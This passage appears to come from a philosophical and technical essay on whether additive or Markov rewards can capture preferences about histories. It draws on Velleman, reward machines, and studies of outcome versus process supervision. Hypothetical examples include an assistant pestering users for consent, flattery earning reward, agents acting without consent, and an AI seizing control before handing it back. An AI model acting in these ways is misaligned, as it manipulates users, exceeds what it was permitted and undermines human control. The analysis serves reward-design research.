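In other words, you can ignore the past when you compare futures. Here A and B must both start from the state where t ends. The condition only concerns which future is better, not by how much, but it leads to almost the same formula. If all gambles over futures rank the same before and after t, then the utilities before and after t represent the same preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two such sets of utilities can differ only in their zero point and scale. So u(t·h) must equal r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is a positive multiplier. Unlike γ(t), this multiplier can be greater than 1.

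Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also studied two stricter conditions. One of them, *additivity*, fixes the multiplier at 1, which gives a plain sum. A path with a better first half and a better second half then has to be better overall. Memorylessness alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one path has a first half worth 1, which multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.5, and a second half worth 10. Its total is 6. Another path has a first half worth 0, which doesn't change the value of what follows, and a second half worth 9. Its total is 9, so it is better overall even though each half is worth less.

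*Path-obliviousness*, the strictest condition, makes the value of a path depend only on where it starts and ends. They think it suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, but not gymnastics, figure skating or diving, where the manner of the performance counts.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a path | A preference it allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | The redeemed marriage over the replaced one |
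| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 | A recovery that makes all later goods count double |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | A loss that makes all later goods count half |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Life C over life A |
| Path-obliviousness | A number for the last state minus a number for the first | Any win at chess over any loss |

### Why the marriages don't fit

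Velleman's example of two marriages violates memorylessness. Suppose a person spends ten hard years with one of two partners, X or Y, then a year alone, and then lives contentedly with either X or Y. Velleman stipulates that the contentment is equally pleasant in every case. The state records only whom the person lives with, if anyone, and how well things are going.

Someone who thinks that later happiness can redeem earlier struggles will have two preferences:

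- After hard years with X, contentment with X is better than contentment with Y.
- After hard years with Y, contentment with Y is better than contentment with X.

For an additive reward to express the first preference, we need:

r(hard with X) + r(alone) + r(content with X) > r(hard with X) + r(alone) + r(content with Y)

The first two terms are the same on both sides, so r(content with X) must be greater than r(content with Y). The second preference likewise requires r(content with Y) to be greater than r(content with X), and no pair of numbers can satisfy both. Discounting doesn't help, and neither does a multiplier above 1, because each multiplies both contentment scores by the same factor. Scoring the decision to move in with X doesn't help either, because the person makes that decision from the same state, living alone, whichever partner the hard years were with.

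A preference about only one of the partners wouldn't cause this problem. If the hard years were always with X, a designer could get the ranking right by scoring contentment with X at 9 and contentment with Y at 8. The contradiction arises because the principle applies equally to Y.

The year spent alone, which isn't in Velleman's story, also matters. Without it, a reward on states and actions could penalize leaving a partner when things are bad. With it, the person leaves in every version, so that penalty is the same in all of them and can't distinguish one from another. Delays like this are common in real life, where years can pass between a sacrifice and what it was for.

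An atomist would say that if the levels of well-being are equal, the two marriages are equally good, and a reward that gives them equal scores is correct. So the derivation shows that a designer who uses an additive reward on these states has taken the atomist's side about the marriages, perhaps without noticing, but it doesn't show that additive rewards are inadequate.

### The same obstacle in simple tasks

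Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found this obstacle in tasks unrelated to the good life. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward on states and actions. One way for Alice to define the task is to list the acceptable *policies*, which are rules that specify which action to take in each state.

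In their simplest interesting counterexample, there are two states and two actions, and Bob should take a different action in each state. We can picture a robot that passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Red then blue is acceptable, and so is blue then red. Suppose a reward makes both of these policies optimal, with the same total V:

r₁(red) + r₂(blue) = V

r₁(blue) + r₂(red) = V

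The four scores therefore add up to 2V. But the two unacceptable policies, red-red and blue-blue, use the same four scores, so their totals also add up to 2V. If red-red scores less than V, blue-blue must score more than V, so Alice can't make both worse than the acceptable policies. The marriages have the same structure, except that the two choices there should match.

Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but should never change it. The state is the agent's position. Suppose the agent can start on any square, and a reward makes all four acceptable policies optimal. Then left, right, up and down must each be a best move from every square. An agent that zigzags also makes a best move every time, so it scores just as well.

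Alice doesn't have to discover such problems by trial and error. Abel and colleagues give a test that works for any finite environment:

1. List the acceptable policies, along with every policy that differs from one of them in exactly one action.
2. For each policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. Its return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards.
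3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every other policy on the list to fall short of them by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

All the requirements are linear in the unknown rewards, so linear programming can solve the last step efficiently. If the largest possible ε is positive, Alice has a reward that expresses the task. Otherwise, no reward on those states and actions does. For the robot, red-red and blue-blue must each score at most V − ε. Adding these two requirements gives 2V ≤ 2V − 2ε, so ε can't be positive.

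Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and their share rose as the policies in a set became less alike. These results show that the problem isn't confined to a few contrived cases, but they don't measure how often designers will run into it, because random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people want done.

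If Alice only wants one particular policy, she can give a reward of +1 for every action that follows it and −1 for every action that doesn't. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that this isn't enough in practice because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. It usually produces an imperfect one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

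They also prove that a reward on states and actions can rarely express a goal such as maximising the smaller of two totals. Suppose a life is only as good as its weaker side, either success at work or friendship, each added up over the years. The best choice then depends on the past, because a year of friendship is worth more to someone who has had a lot of success and few friends. This isn't a preference about order, since rearranging the years wouldn't change how good the life is.

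### Slopes are easier than stories

Preferences about slope cause much less trouble. An additive reward can score a stage in any way, not just by its level of well-being. Squaring each level, for example, favours great joys and sorrows over steady contentment, so a life with levels 8 and 2 scores 68, while a life with levels 5 and 5 scores only 50.

An additive reward can also favour goods that come later. Ordinary discounting favours earlier ones, which is why the declining life B (8, 6, 4, 2) scored higher than the improving life A (2, 4, 6, 8), by 18.1 to 16.3, at γ = 0.9. If each stage instead counts 1.1 times as much as the one before, A scores 24.3 and B scores 22.1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula allows such a multiplier, but Bowling and colleagues' does not.

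A simpler method satisfies both. If the state includes the person's age, the reward can directly give later stages more weight. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and no discounting, A scores 60 and B scores 40. Slote's view, that goods count for more when they come late, therefore requires only the person's age in the state. For Fletcher's view, the reward can count the last level a second time when the life ends.

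If a bonus for improvement counts gains and losses equally, its total depends only on where the path starts and ends, even though it looks more like a judgement about the whole path. The intermediate levels cancel, leaving the last level minus the first. This is the formula for a path-oblivious preference, the strictest condition in the table.

A life that goes 2, 6, 4, 8 has the same total and the same first and last levels as life A, so a linear bonus treats a climb with a setback as equal to a steady climb. Glasgow's own view may be subtler. Suppose each point gained adds 0.5 and each point lost subtracts 1. Life A still gets 20 + 3 = 23, but the life with the setback gets 20 + 4 − 2 = 22. Applying this rule requires the previous level as well as the current one, which adds one number to the state.

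Discounting interferes with these bonuses too. If γ is 0.9 and each point gained or lost is worth k, life A gains a bonus of about 4.88k, and life B loses the same amount. A then scores higher than B when k is above about 0.19. A designer who wants a discounted reward to be neutral between the two lives would have to add a small bonus for improvement to cancel the discount.

All these views need at most one or two numbers from the past, such as an age or a previous level, but narrative relations can need a different fact for every story.

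### Putting the past into the state

The usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. In the marriage example, the state could also record who the person spent the hard years with. "Content with X after hard years with X" and "content with X after hard years with Y" are then different states with different scores, say 9 and 8, so the contradiction disappears. For the agent on the grid, the state only needs to include the direction of the last move, and the reward can then subtract a point for every turn.

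Reward machines do this in an organised way. Suppose a software assistant may delete a user's folder of old photos, but only after asking and getting permission. A machine for "ask consent, then act" needs three memory values while the task is running:

| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | Assistant asks | Waiting | 0 |
| No permission | Assistant deletes | Finished | −10 |
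| Waiting | User says yes | Permitted | 0 |
| Waiting | User says no | No permission | 0 |
| Waiting | Assistant deletes | Finished | −10 |
| Permitted | User withdraws permission | No permission | 0 |
| Permitted | Assistant deletes | Finished | +1 |

If the assistant asks, gets a yes and then deletes the folder, it earns 1. If it deletes the folder first, then asks and gets a yes, it earns −10. Both cases include the same three events and end with the folder gone, so a reward based only on the final state of the disk or on an unordered checklist of events would be the same for both.

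The machine also has a flaw. After a refusal, the memory goes back to "no permission", so the assistant can ask again without penalty, and a system trained on this reward may learn to pester the user until they give in. We could prevent this by adding a fourth memory value, "refused", in which the assistant loses a point for every new request. The designer has to think of this in advance, because a reward that includes some of the past can still leave out a part that matters.

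More memory also makes learning harder. If ten folders each need their own permission, and each folder has four possible memory values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million. The number of states the agent has to learn from is multiplied by that amount.

Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* that much of that learning is redundant. A corridor leads to the same place whether or not the robot has already collected the coffee, but a standard algorithm that treats each pair of location and memory as a separate state has to relearn where the corridor leads for every memory value. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns how the environment works only once and separately learns how events change the memory.

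In a task with 100 locations, 4 actions and 10 memory values, the standard approach would have to learn about 100 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 combinations. QR-Max would have to learn 100 × 4 = 400 facts about the environment and at most 100 × 10 = 1,000 about the memory. In the experiments, QR-Max tried each action in each location 39 times but needed only one observation for each fact about the memory. At those rates, the standard approach would need 156,000 observations and QR-Max would need at most 16,600.

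On a simulated office floor of 12 by 9 squares, R-Max, the standard algorithm that QR-Max builds on, took 272,080 steps on average to find an optimal policy, while QR-Max took 24,222. A version that received the reward machine in advance took 3,125. The experiments used small grid worlds, and the agent could always observe the current memory value. An assistant that had to guess whether the user had agreed would face a harder problem.

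Most reward machines also rely on labels for what has happened, such as "user says yes", which come from separate code that a person writes for each environment and task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for this code by applying simple formulas directly to the state, such as whether a coordinate lies within a certain range. One of the paper's algorithms also learns the machine itself, starting with a single memory value and building a new machine whenever the observed rewards contradict the current one. Formulas about coordinates work well for conditions like "the robot is in the left office", but it is much harder to write one for "the user agreed freely".

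Learning the machine from people's judgements has its own difficulties. In the method Rens and Raskin (2020) use in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, the learner can ask a teacher what rewards a particular sequence of events should get and whether its current machine is right. If the machine is wrong, the teacher has to supply a sequence on which it fails. The maximum number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of memory values, which is manageable. But real teachers usually can't say whether a whole machine is right, so the learner has to test it on many sequences instead. These tests can be conclusive only if we assume a limit on how much memory the correct machine needs.

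People also give inconsistent scores. If the same sequence gets 0.95 on one occasion and 1 on another, no ordinary reward machine can fit both scores. A learner may also keep adding memory values to fit differences that are only noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* avoids this by letting the machine output a range of rewards, but the learner needs a bound on the noise in advance.

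### If every history can count, what is ruled out?

A reward that took the entire past as input would avoid all the contradictions above. Bowling and colleagues show how to construct one for any preference that meets the first four axioms. At each step t after a history h, the agent receives the amount by which the new step changes the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The intermediate terms in these rewards cancel, so the rewards sum to the utility of the whole path. The reward hypothesis then holds trivially, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With five possible events at each of ten steps, there are 9,765,625 different paths, and each can have any utility.

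If a utility function can rate whole histories, then for any history of behaviour there is one that rates it above all others. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can describe it as perfectly maximising a utility function that gives 1 if it makes exactly those twitches and 0 otherwise. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't tell us what it will do. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research organisation AI Impacts credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with making the general argument in 2018.

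Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, gives the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, and then another cent to swap back. If the customer cares which pizza they end up with, they are wasting money. But they may not care about pizza at all and may be buying cheap entertainment, because they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. We can call the behaviour irrational only if we decide that the waiter's running doesn't count.

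Moral philosophers have a similar debate about *consequentializing*, which means restating a moral rule as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. For example, many people think you shouldn't lie even to prevent two other people from lying, which seems to conflict with the idea that we should always bring about the best outcome. We can remove the conflict by including "I lied" in the description of the outcome and ranking outcomes that contain it below those in which two other people lied. Defenders think this shows that moral theories differ mainly in how they rank outcomes. Critics reply that a framework that can accommodate any rule doesn't explain why lying is wrong.

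For someone designing a reward, the worry about triviality matters more than the critics' complaint about explanation, because training uses the ranking regardless of the reason behind it. If a designer may add any fact about the past to the state, an additive reward can express nearly every preference, so the fact that it can express a particular preference is no reason to choose that one.

A reward with a small, fixed memory does rule out some preferences. The consent machine, for example, can't reward the assistant for deleting photos on Tuesdays or after exactly three requests. Its designer has assumed that the only thing that matters about the past is whether permission is currently in place. The example of the pestering assistant showed that this assumption can be wrong.

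Some of what people care about isn't in the history at all. Byrnes wants an AI system to prefer plans in which humans remain in control. A system that only preferred humans *ending up* in control could take power now and hand it back much later. You could tell the two apart from a full record of the path. But a commenter on his post argued that being able to switch a system off is about what *would* happen if you tried, which isn't in the record if you never try. Skalse and Abate call goals like this *modal*. They give the example of telling an agent that it should always be *able* to return to where it started, and they prove that rewards on states and actions typically can't express such goals. Consent is also partly modal, since a yes means little if the assistant would have deleted the photos anyway.

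Memorylessness provides a test of which facts in the history the state must keep. Two pasts can share a state if preferences between all possible futures, including gambles, are the same after both. Whether permission was given on a Monday or a Tuesday doesn't affect these preferences, so the state can omit the day. But deleting the photos is better than leaving them if permission was given and worse if it was refused, so the state must include the answer. An atomist would also let ten hard years with X and ten hard years with Y share a state, while Velleman would keep them separate. A designer can use the theorems to find the drawbacks of each choice, but not to decide which is right.

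## When is it enough to judge only the result?

In some tasks, a designer can base the reward on the result alone. Suppose a program has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If it answers 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them and see that it is right. The answer deserves the same score whether the program tried every small number in turn, used a theorem or guessed, so the reward can simply be 1 for a correct pair and 0 for anything else.

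The task meets four conditions:

1. *The steps have no value or disvalue of their own.* Trying 7 as a factor and failing doesn't wrong anyone.
2. *The final state records whatever did matter.* We only wanted the two factors, and they are in the answer.
3. *The check on the result is reliable.* Multiplication never accepts a wrong pair.
4. *Good results are hard to reach by bad means.* A program could steal the answer from someone else's computer, but with a number this small it is easier to do the division.

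The first three conditions are enough for an end-state reward to rank every path correctly. If the first or second fails, the reward can't distinguish a good path from a bad one with the same result. How much that matters depends on the fourth condition. If bad paths almost never lead to good results, training on results will discourage them anyway.

Uesato and colleagues proposed a similar rule of thumb in 2022, recommending outcome feedback for tasks with a "reliable and complete evaluation metric". One of their examples is computer chip layout, which engineers can score by area and power consumption. Scoring each design decision instead would require detailed expert knowledge.

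Board games played by software also meet the conditions. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human from a simple reward for winning. Sacrificing stones harms nobody, the final board shows who won, counting the score is exact, and the software allows only legal moves. The fourth condition can fail when people play, because a player who secretly consults a computer can reach the same final position as an honest one. A game's score isn't supposed to measure how well the player's life is going, so a comeback and an easy win can count the same, even though holists might say the comeback means more in the player's life.

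### What the check covers

Mathematics and programming usually meet the first condition, since false starts in scratch work don't hurt anyone. Whether they meet the second and third depends on what we count as the result.

In a school problem with a numerical answer, the checker only compares two numbers. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to calculate how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, but then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12, which is right. The faulty step doesn't matter to someone buying masks, but it does matter to a child learning from the solution.

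When the result is a formal proof, judging it also means judging the reasoning. A proof checker such as Lean checks every line of the proof, so only the failed drafts go unchecked.

Tests for computer code check less than that. A program that sorts short lists correctly but loses items from lists of more than 100 will pass if no test uses a long list. The third condition fails here, and more tests would fix the problem. A program might also delete a user's folder to make room for its own files and still pass every test. The second condition fails in this case because the tests check only the program's output. If the designer included the rest of the disk in the final state, an end-state reward could penalize the deletion.

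When a trustworthy checker exists, scoring the result takes little compute and is hard to game, as *VeriGate* points out, while a model that has learned to score steps can be biased. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned step scores by having a program check each step against a declaration of its expected input and output types. This check catches a step that returns text where a number belongs, but it may miss a wrong number.

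### Do step scores improve the answers?

Researchers have compared outcome and process supervision mainly on mathematics problems, and their main measure of success is the share of final answers that are right. If process supervision does better on this measure, that shows it helps a model learn to get right answers. But a bad step affects the measure only if it makes the final answer wrong, so neither a win nor a tie would show whether the steps matter morally.

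In the first large comparison, Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One learned from whether each attempt reached the right answer. The other learned from human raters, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. When the reward models chose among attempts by a model trained to imitate human solutions, 14.8% of the answers were wrong with the outcome-trained reward model and 14.1% with the step-trained one.

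The outcome-trained reward model had apparently learned to judge steps, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a faulty step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. When they trained a solver with this reward model instead of a direct check on the answers, the share of right answers with a mistaken step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

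In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder problems and far more data. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model based on GPT-4, which then picked the best of many solutions. They did not train the solver on these labels. The reward model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that the individual steps were correct, so ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct give a score of about 0.60.

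This reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. It labelled the same solutions in two ways, marking each step and judging the solution as a whole. A third set of labels recorded only whether the final answer matched the correct one. Step labels produced the best reward models, followed by whole-solution judgements and then answer matching.

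Verdicts on whole solutions beat answer matching because they didn't reward right answers reached by faulty reasoning, so the fourth condition was not fully met. Step labels did better still, although they reject the same solutions as the verdicts and add only the location of the first mistake. Their further advantage therefore comes entirely from making learning easier.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that process feedback for a reward model improved results on a mathematics benchmark about as much as training the underlying model with eight times the computing power. Equivalent computing power is a sensible measure of a gain in learning, but not of how wrong a lie is.

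More recently, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the solver itself in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using a very small language model (half a billion parameters) and the GSM8K problems. Their outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that ran too long. They also tried mixtures of the two, and examined the reasoning on 45 of the 1,319 test questions.

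| Training reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |

Accuracy was ten points higher with the process reward than with the outcome reward. The untrained model scored 33%, but it had to answer without writing out its steps, so part of the improvement over that score may come from working step by step. The experiment used only one very small model, and larger models may not show the same gap between the two rewards.

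The last column is more surprising because the model trained on the process reward alone had the lowest share of valid reasoning, although according to the abstract this reward leads to more valid steps. The model tended to write long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. With only 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% is eight solutions, so it may partly be chance. Still, the reward that improved the answers most didn't produce better reasoning, and someone who wanted sound reasoning for its own sake would choose the model trained on 90% process and 10% outcome.

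### Is it harder to learn from results?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor that grows as a power of the task's length. Their learner is given a fixed set of recorded paths and the total reward for each, but not how much each step contributed. It fits step scores whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then trains on those scores.

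It may seem impossible to recover step scores from totals, because an error in one step could cancel an error in another. But suppose that two trails lead to a mountain hut and two more lead from the hut to the summit, and hikers rate only the whole trip:

| | Then the ridge | Then the gully |
|---|---|---|
| Forest trail to the hut | 7 | 5 |
| Lake trail to the hut | 4 | 2 |

The forest trail is worth 3 points more than the lake trail whichever way the hikers continue, and the ridge is worth 2 points more than the gully whichever trail they took to get there. We can't tell how many points belong to the first half of the trip, but we don't need to know that to choose the best route. The method works because both trails pass through the same hut, so we can compare different beginnings with the same ending.

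For any policy, the theorem limits the error in the predicted total reward to a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded paths, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The error shrinks as n grows. If a task becomes twice as long, keeping the same error limit takes eight times as many paths. The number of paths needed grows quickly with task length, but much more slowly than exponentially.

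C measures *coverage*. To compute it, we divide how often the new policy takes each action in each state by how often the recorded paths contain that action there, then take the largest ratio. If the new policy takes an action in a state where the recorded paths never do, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Suppose the recorded paths turn left or right at random at each of 20 junctions, and the new policy always turns left. The new policy turns left twice as often as the data at every junction, so C is 2. But the full sequence of 20 left turns is 2²⁰ times as common under the new policy, which is more than a million. Researchers had worried that learning from totals would depend on this whole-path ratio. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single states and actions is enough.

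The advantage disappears when each state contains the whole past. In a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and C becomes as large as the ratio for whole paths. Adding the past to the state, as in the example of the two marriages, has the same effect, because fewer paths then share a state.

The theorem also covers only data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to gather its own data by trying things. The paper gives an efficient method for environments where one well-chosen dataset could cover everything the learner might do. But it also constructs a two-step task where the number of attempts needed to learn from only the total reward grows exponentially with the number of features that affect the reward. If the learner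 sees the reward for each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

Learning to check solutions is a separate problem from learning to produce them. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) derives that a checker needs about n / ln n times as many examples if it learns from results instead of steps, where n is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. An experiment on mathematics problems measured a ratio of 4.8, compared with a predicted 5.4 or so before allowing for label errors. The gap arises only if different reasoning can lead to the same answers. Guo notes that this doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because their theorem allows factors of this size. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the stronger claim that step labels are necessary beyond a certain length.

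These results concern how much data a learner needs, and none of them shows that an end-state reward is morally sufficient. In the theorem by Jia and colleagues, the total includes the reward or penalty for every step. If the penalty for deceiving a user is 5 points, one deception lowers the path's total by 5. The theorem compares two ways of giving the learner the same judgement of the path. It doesn't cover a reward that leaves out this penalty because the final state looks fine.

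### Step scores derived from results

Jia and colleagues also show how to score steps without having anyone judge them. They use an *advantage function*, which measures how much an action improves the expected result over what a reference policy would normally achieve from that point. A developer can estimate it by letting a reference model finish the task many times from each point and recording how often it succeeds.

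Suppose a reference model normally solves a certain problem by brute force, which works 70% of the time. It could start with a substitution instead, but it would then always make a wrong next move, although there is a right one that guarantees success. A different way to score steps is a *Q-function*, which gives each action the expected result itself, without subtracting what the reference model would normally achieve. The two methods favour different routes:

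| Route | Chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, then carry on | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Substitution, then the right move | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.7 + 1 = 0.3 |

Adding up Q-values gives brute force the higher score because its 70% chance of success is counted twice, whereas adding up advantages correctly puts the substitution ahead. On average, the advantages along a path add up to the improvement over the reference model, here 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Since the reference model's success rate is fixed, maximising the sum of advantages also maximises success. Jia and colleagues prove that this holds for any reference policy, although the estimates may need a lot of data.

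A developer who trains on these scores is using process supervision, but the scores still depend only on results. If flattering a customer makes a good rating more likely, flattery gets a positive advantage. A step that is wrong in itself gets a low score only if it makes the result worse. Uesato and colleagues mention that human raters can have the same problem, because someone asked to evaluate a step may instead judge where it is likely to lead.

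### How often does bad reasoning give a right answer?

The fourth condition is the easiest to measure. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models solving mathematics problems with language models judging pairs of responses to a request, where they wrote a critique and chose the better response. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics. When the models judged pairs, flawed critiques accompanied correct choices in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a smaller model built for such judgements.

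In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and picks the first because it is better structured. A human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so some of the critiques they counted as flawed may have been good ones that made a different point.

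They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right answer, that a share s of all attempts are sound, and that an unsound attempt gets the right answer with probability g. Then:

share of right answers with unsound reasoning = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If 60% of attempts are sound and an unsound one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the right number, only about 1 in 1,500 right answers comes from unsound reasoning. If there are only two options and an unsound attempt picks the right one half the time, 25% of right answers do. According to Wang and colleagues, developers often remove multiple-choice questions from mathematics training or rewrite them as open questions, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

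The formula also shows that a large number of possible answers isn't always enough. On a very hard problem, where only 1% of attempts are sound, the same 1 in 1,000 chance means about 9% of right answers come from unsound reasoning.

When good results depend on good steps, a model can learn to recognise good steps from results alone. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to read a solution, think about it, label each step as valid or invalid, and then judge whether the whole solution was correct. They based the reward only on this final judgement. Even so, on a benchmark for finding the first faulty step in mathematics, one model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100 and another's from 60.3 to 85.2. The training used only 3,200 solutions. Models that labelled the steps without thinking first barely improved.

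Fan and colleagues explain this with an inequality about the information in the model's written thoughts:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the result − uncertainty left by wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the result once the steps are known

Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain after the verdict. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly settles whether the answer is right, so the last term of the inequality, the uncertainty left once those steps are known, is close to 0. The model's thoughts must then contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the last term were 0.6 bits, the lower limit would be negative, and the inequality would not show that the thoughts contain any information about the steps.

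The inequality also may not help if a model finds a shortcut. One weaker model quickly got better at predicting whether solutions were right, but its ability to find the faulty step improved at first and then got worse. A developer who looked only at its verdicts would have seen steady improvement.

The method helped less with language models that act as agents, for example by searching the web or using software. For three models, average accuracy at finding an agent's first mistake rose from 42.5% to 45.0%, 43.7% to 49.1% and 41.5% to 46.0%, though the third model's fell from 56.8% to 53.6% on one set of questions. Fan and colleagues think this is because agents often fail by leaving something out, gathering too little evidence or exploring in the wrong direction, even though no single step is clearly invalid. The success or failure of an agent's task therefore reveals less about its individual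 steps than a right or wrong answer does in mathematics.

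## When does judging only the result miss a wrong?

Two customer-service agents, both language models with access to an airline's booking system, get the same request to cancel a flight. The first asks the caller to prove who they are, explains that the refund will be a voucher, and cancels once the caller agrees. The second cancels as soon as it has the booking number. The caller really was the customer and would have accepted a voucher. Both databases now show a cancelled booking and a $200 voucher.

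An end-state reward based on the database has to give both agents the same score because the two databases are identical, and more training data wouldn't change that. Yet the second agent would have cancelled the flight for anyone who had found the booking number on a discarded boarding pass, and it never asked whether the customer wanted a voucher. The final state doesn't record everything that mattered, so the second condition for relying on results fails.

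### Which wrongs leave a trace?

A designer can look for this problem by asking, for each morally relevant fact, whether the final state would differ without it.

| What happened | What the final state shows |
|---|---|
| A cleaning robot breaks a vase | Broken pieces |
| An assistant deletes the only copy of a file | A missing file |
| An assistant looks through someone's medical records for no good reason | Nothing, unless the system logs who opened them |
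| An agent lies to a customer, who never finds out | At most, a false belief |
| A delivery robot runs a red light and hits nobody | A delivered parcel |
| An agent promises to pay on Monday and pays on Friday | The full payment |

Damage usually leaves a trace, so a fuller description of the final state can reveal it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that a robot vacuum can clean a room in many unacceptable ways, such as by breaking a vase or harming a cat. A reward for a clean floor penalizes neither. In the late 2010s, AI safety researchers studied cases like this as the problem of *side effects*, and many of their solutions compared states.

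The simplest solution subtracts a penalty for every difference between the room at the end and the room at the start. But people also change rooms, so the robot would gain by stopping someone from eating a sandwich. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but can lead the robot to undo its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for catching a vase as it falls off a shelf can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by smashing the vase, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Later proposals made a new comparison at every step, or penalised only the loss of options, such as the ability to put things back.

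Designers can also keep records so that more wrongs leave a trace. For example, a log of who opened which file exposes a breach of privacy. But a complete log in the final state records the whole path, so a reward that uses it judges the path, even though it technically depends only on the final state. Some wrongs are hard to find even in a log. The judge has to know the truth to recognise a lie, and if an agent has changed a customer's views so that they approve of the result, the log may show only that the customer is satisfied.

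Risks are a partial exception, because an end-state reward can account for them on average. Suppose that 1 in 200 callers is an impostor and each wrongful cancellation costs $400. Skipping the identity check then costs an average of $2 per call. An agent trained on a reward that subtracts the cost of wrongful cancellations will learn to check, even though nobody scores the check. But this only works if impostors are about as common in training as in real life, and if someone notices the wrongful cancellations. If every simulated caller is genuine, skipping the check saves time and is never penalized. An accident that happens once in ten million calls will probably never come up in training.

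### Why making up for a harm doesn't erase it

Suppose an agent takes $300 from a customer's account on Monday without asking, uses it to cover someone else's shortfall, and returns it on Friday with an extra $20. The customer didn't need the money that week. A reward based on the customer's final balance ranks this above leaving the account alone.

Most people would say the customer still has a complaint, because it was up to the customer whether to lend the money. The agent owes the customer something because of what it did on Monday, so paying the debt can't show that Monday's act was fine. Velleman argued that a person can redeem a past hardship by what they make of it, but that wouldn't excuse whoever caused the hardship.

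Sometimes no wrong remains after payment. A car rental company that charges a fixed fee for late returns has agreed to them at that price. The designer therefore has to know whether a payment is a price both sides accepted in advance or an attempt to make up for a wrong.

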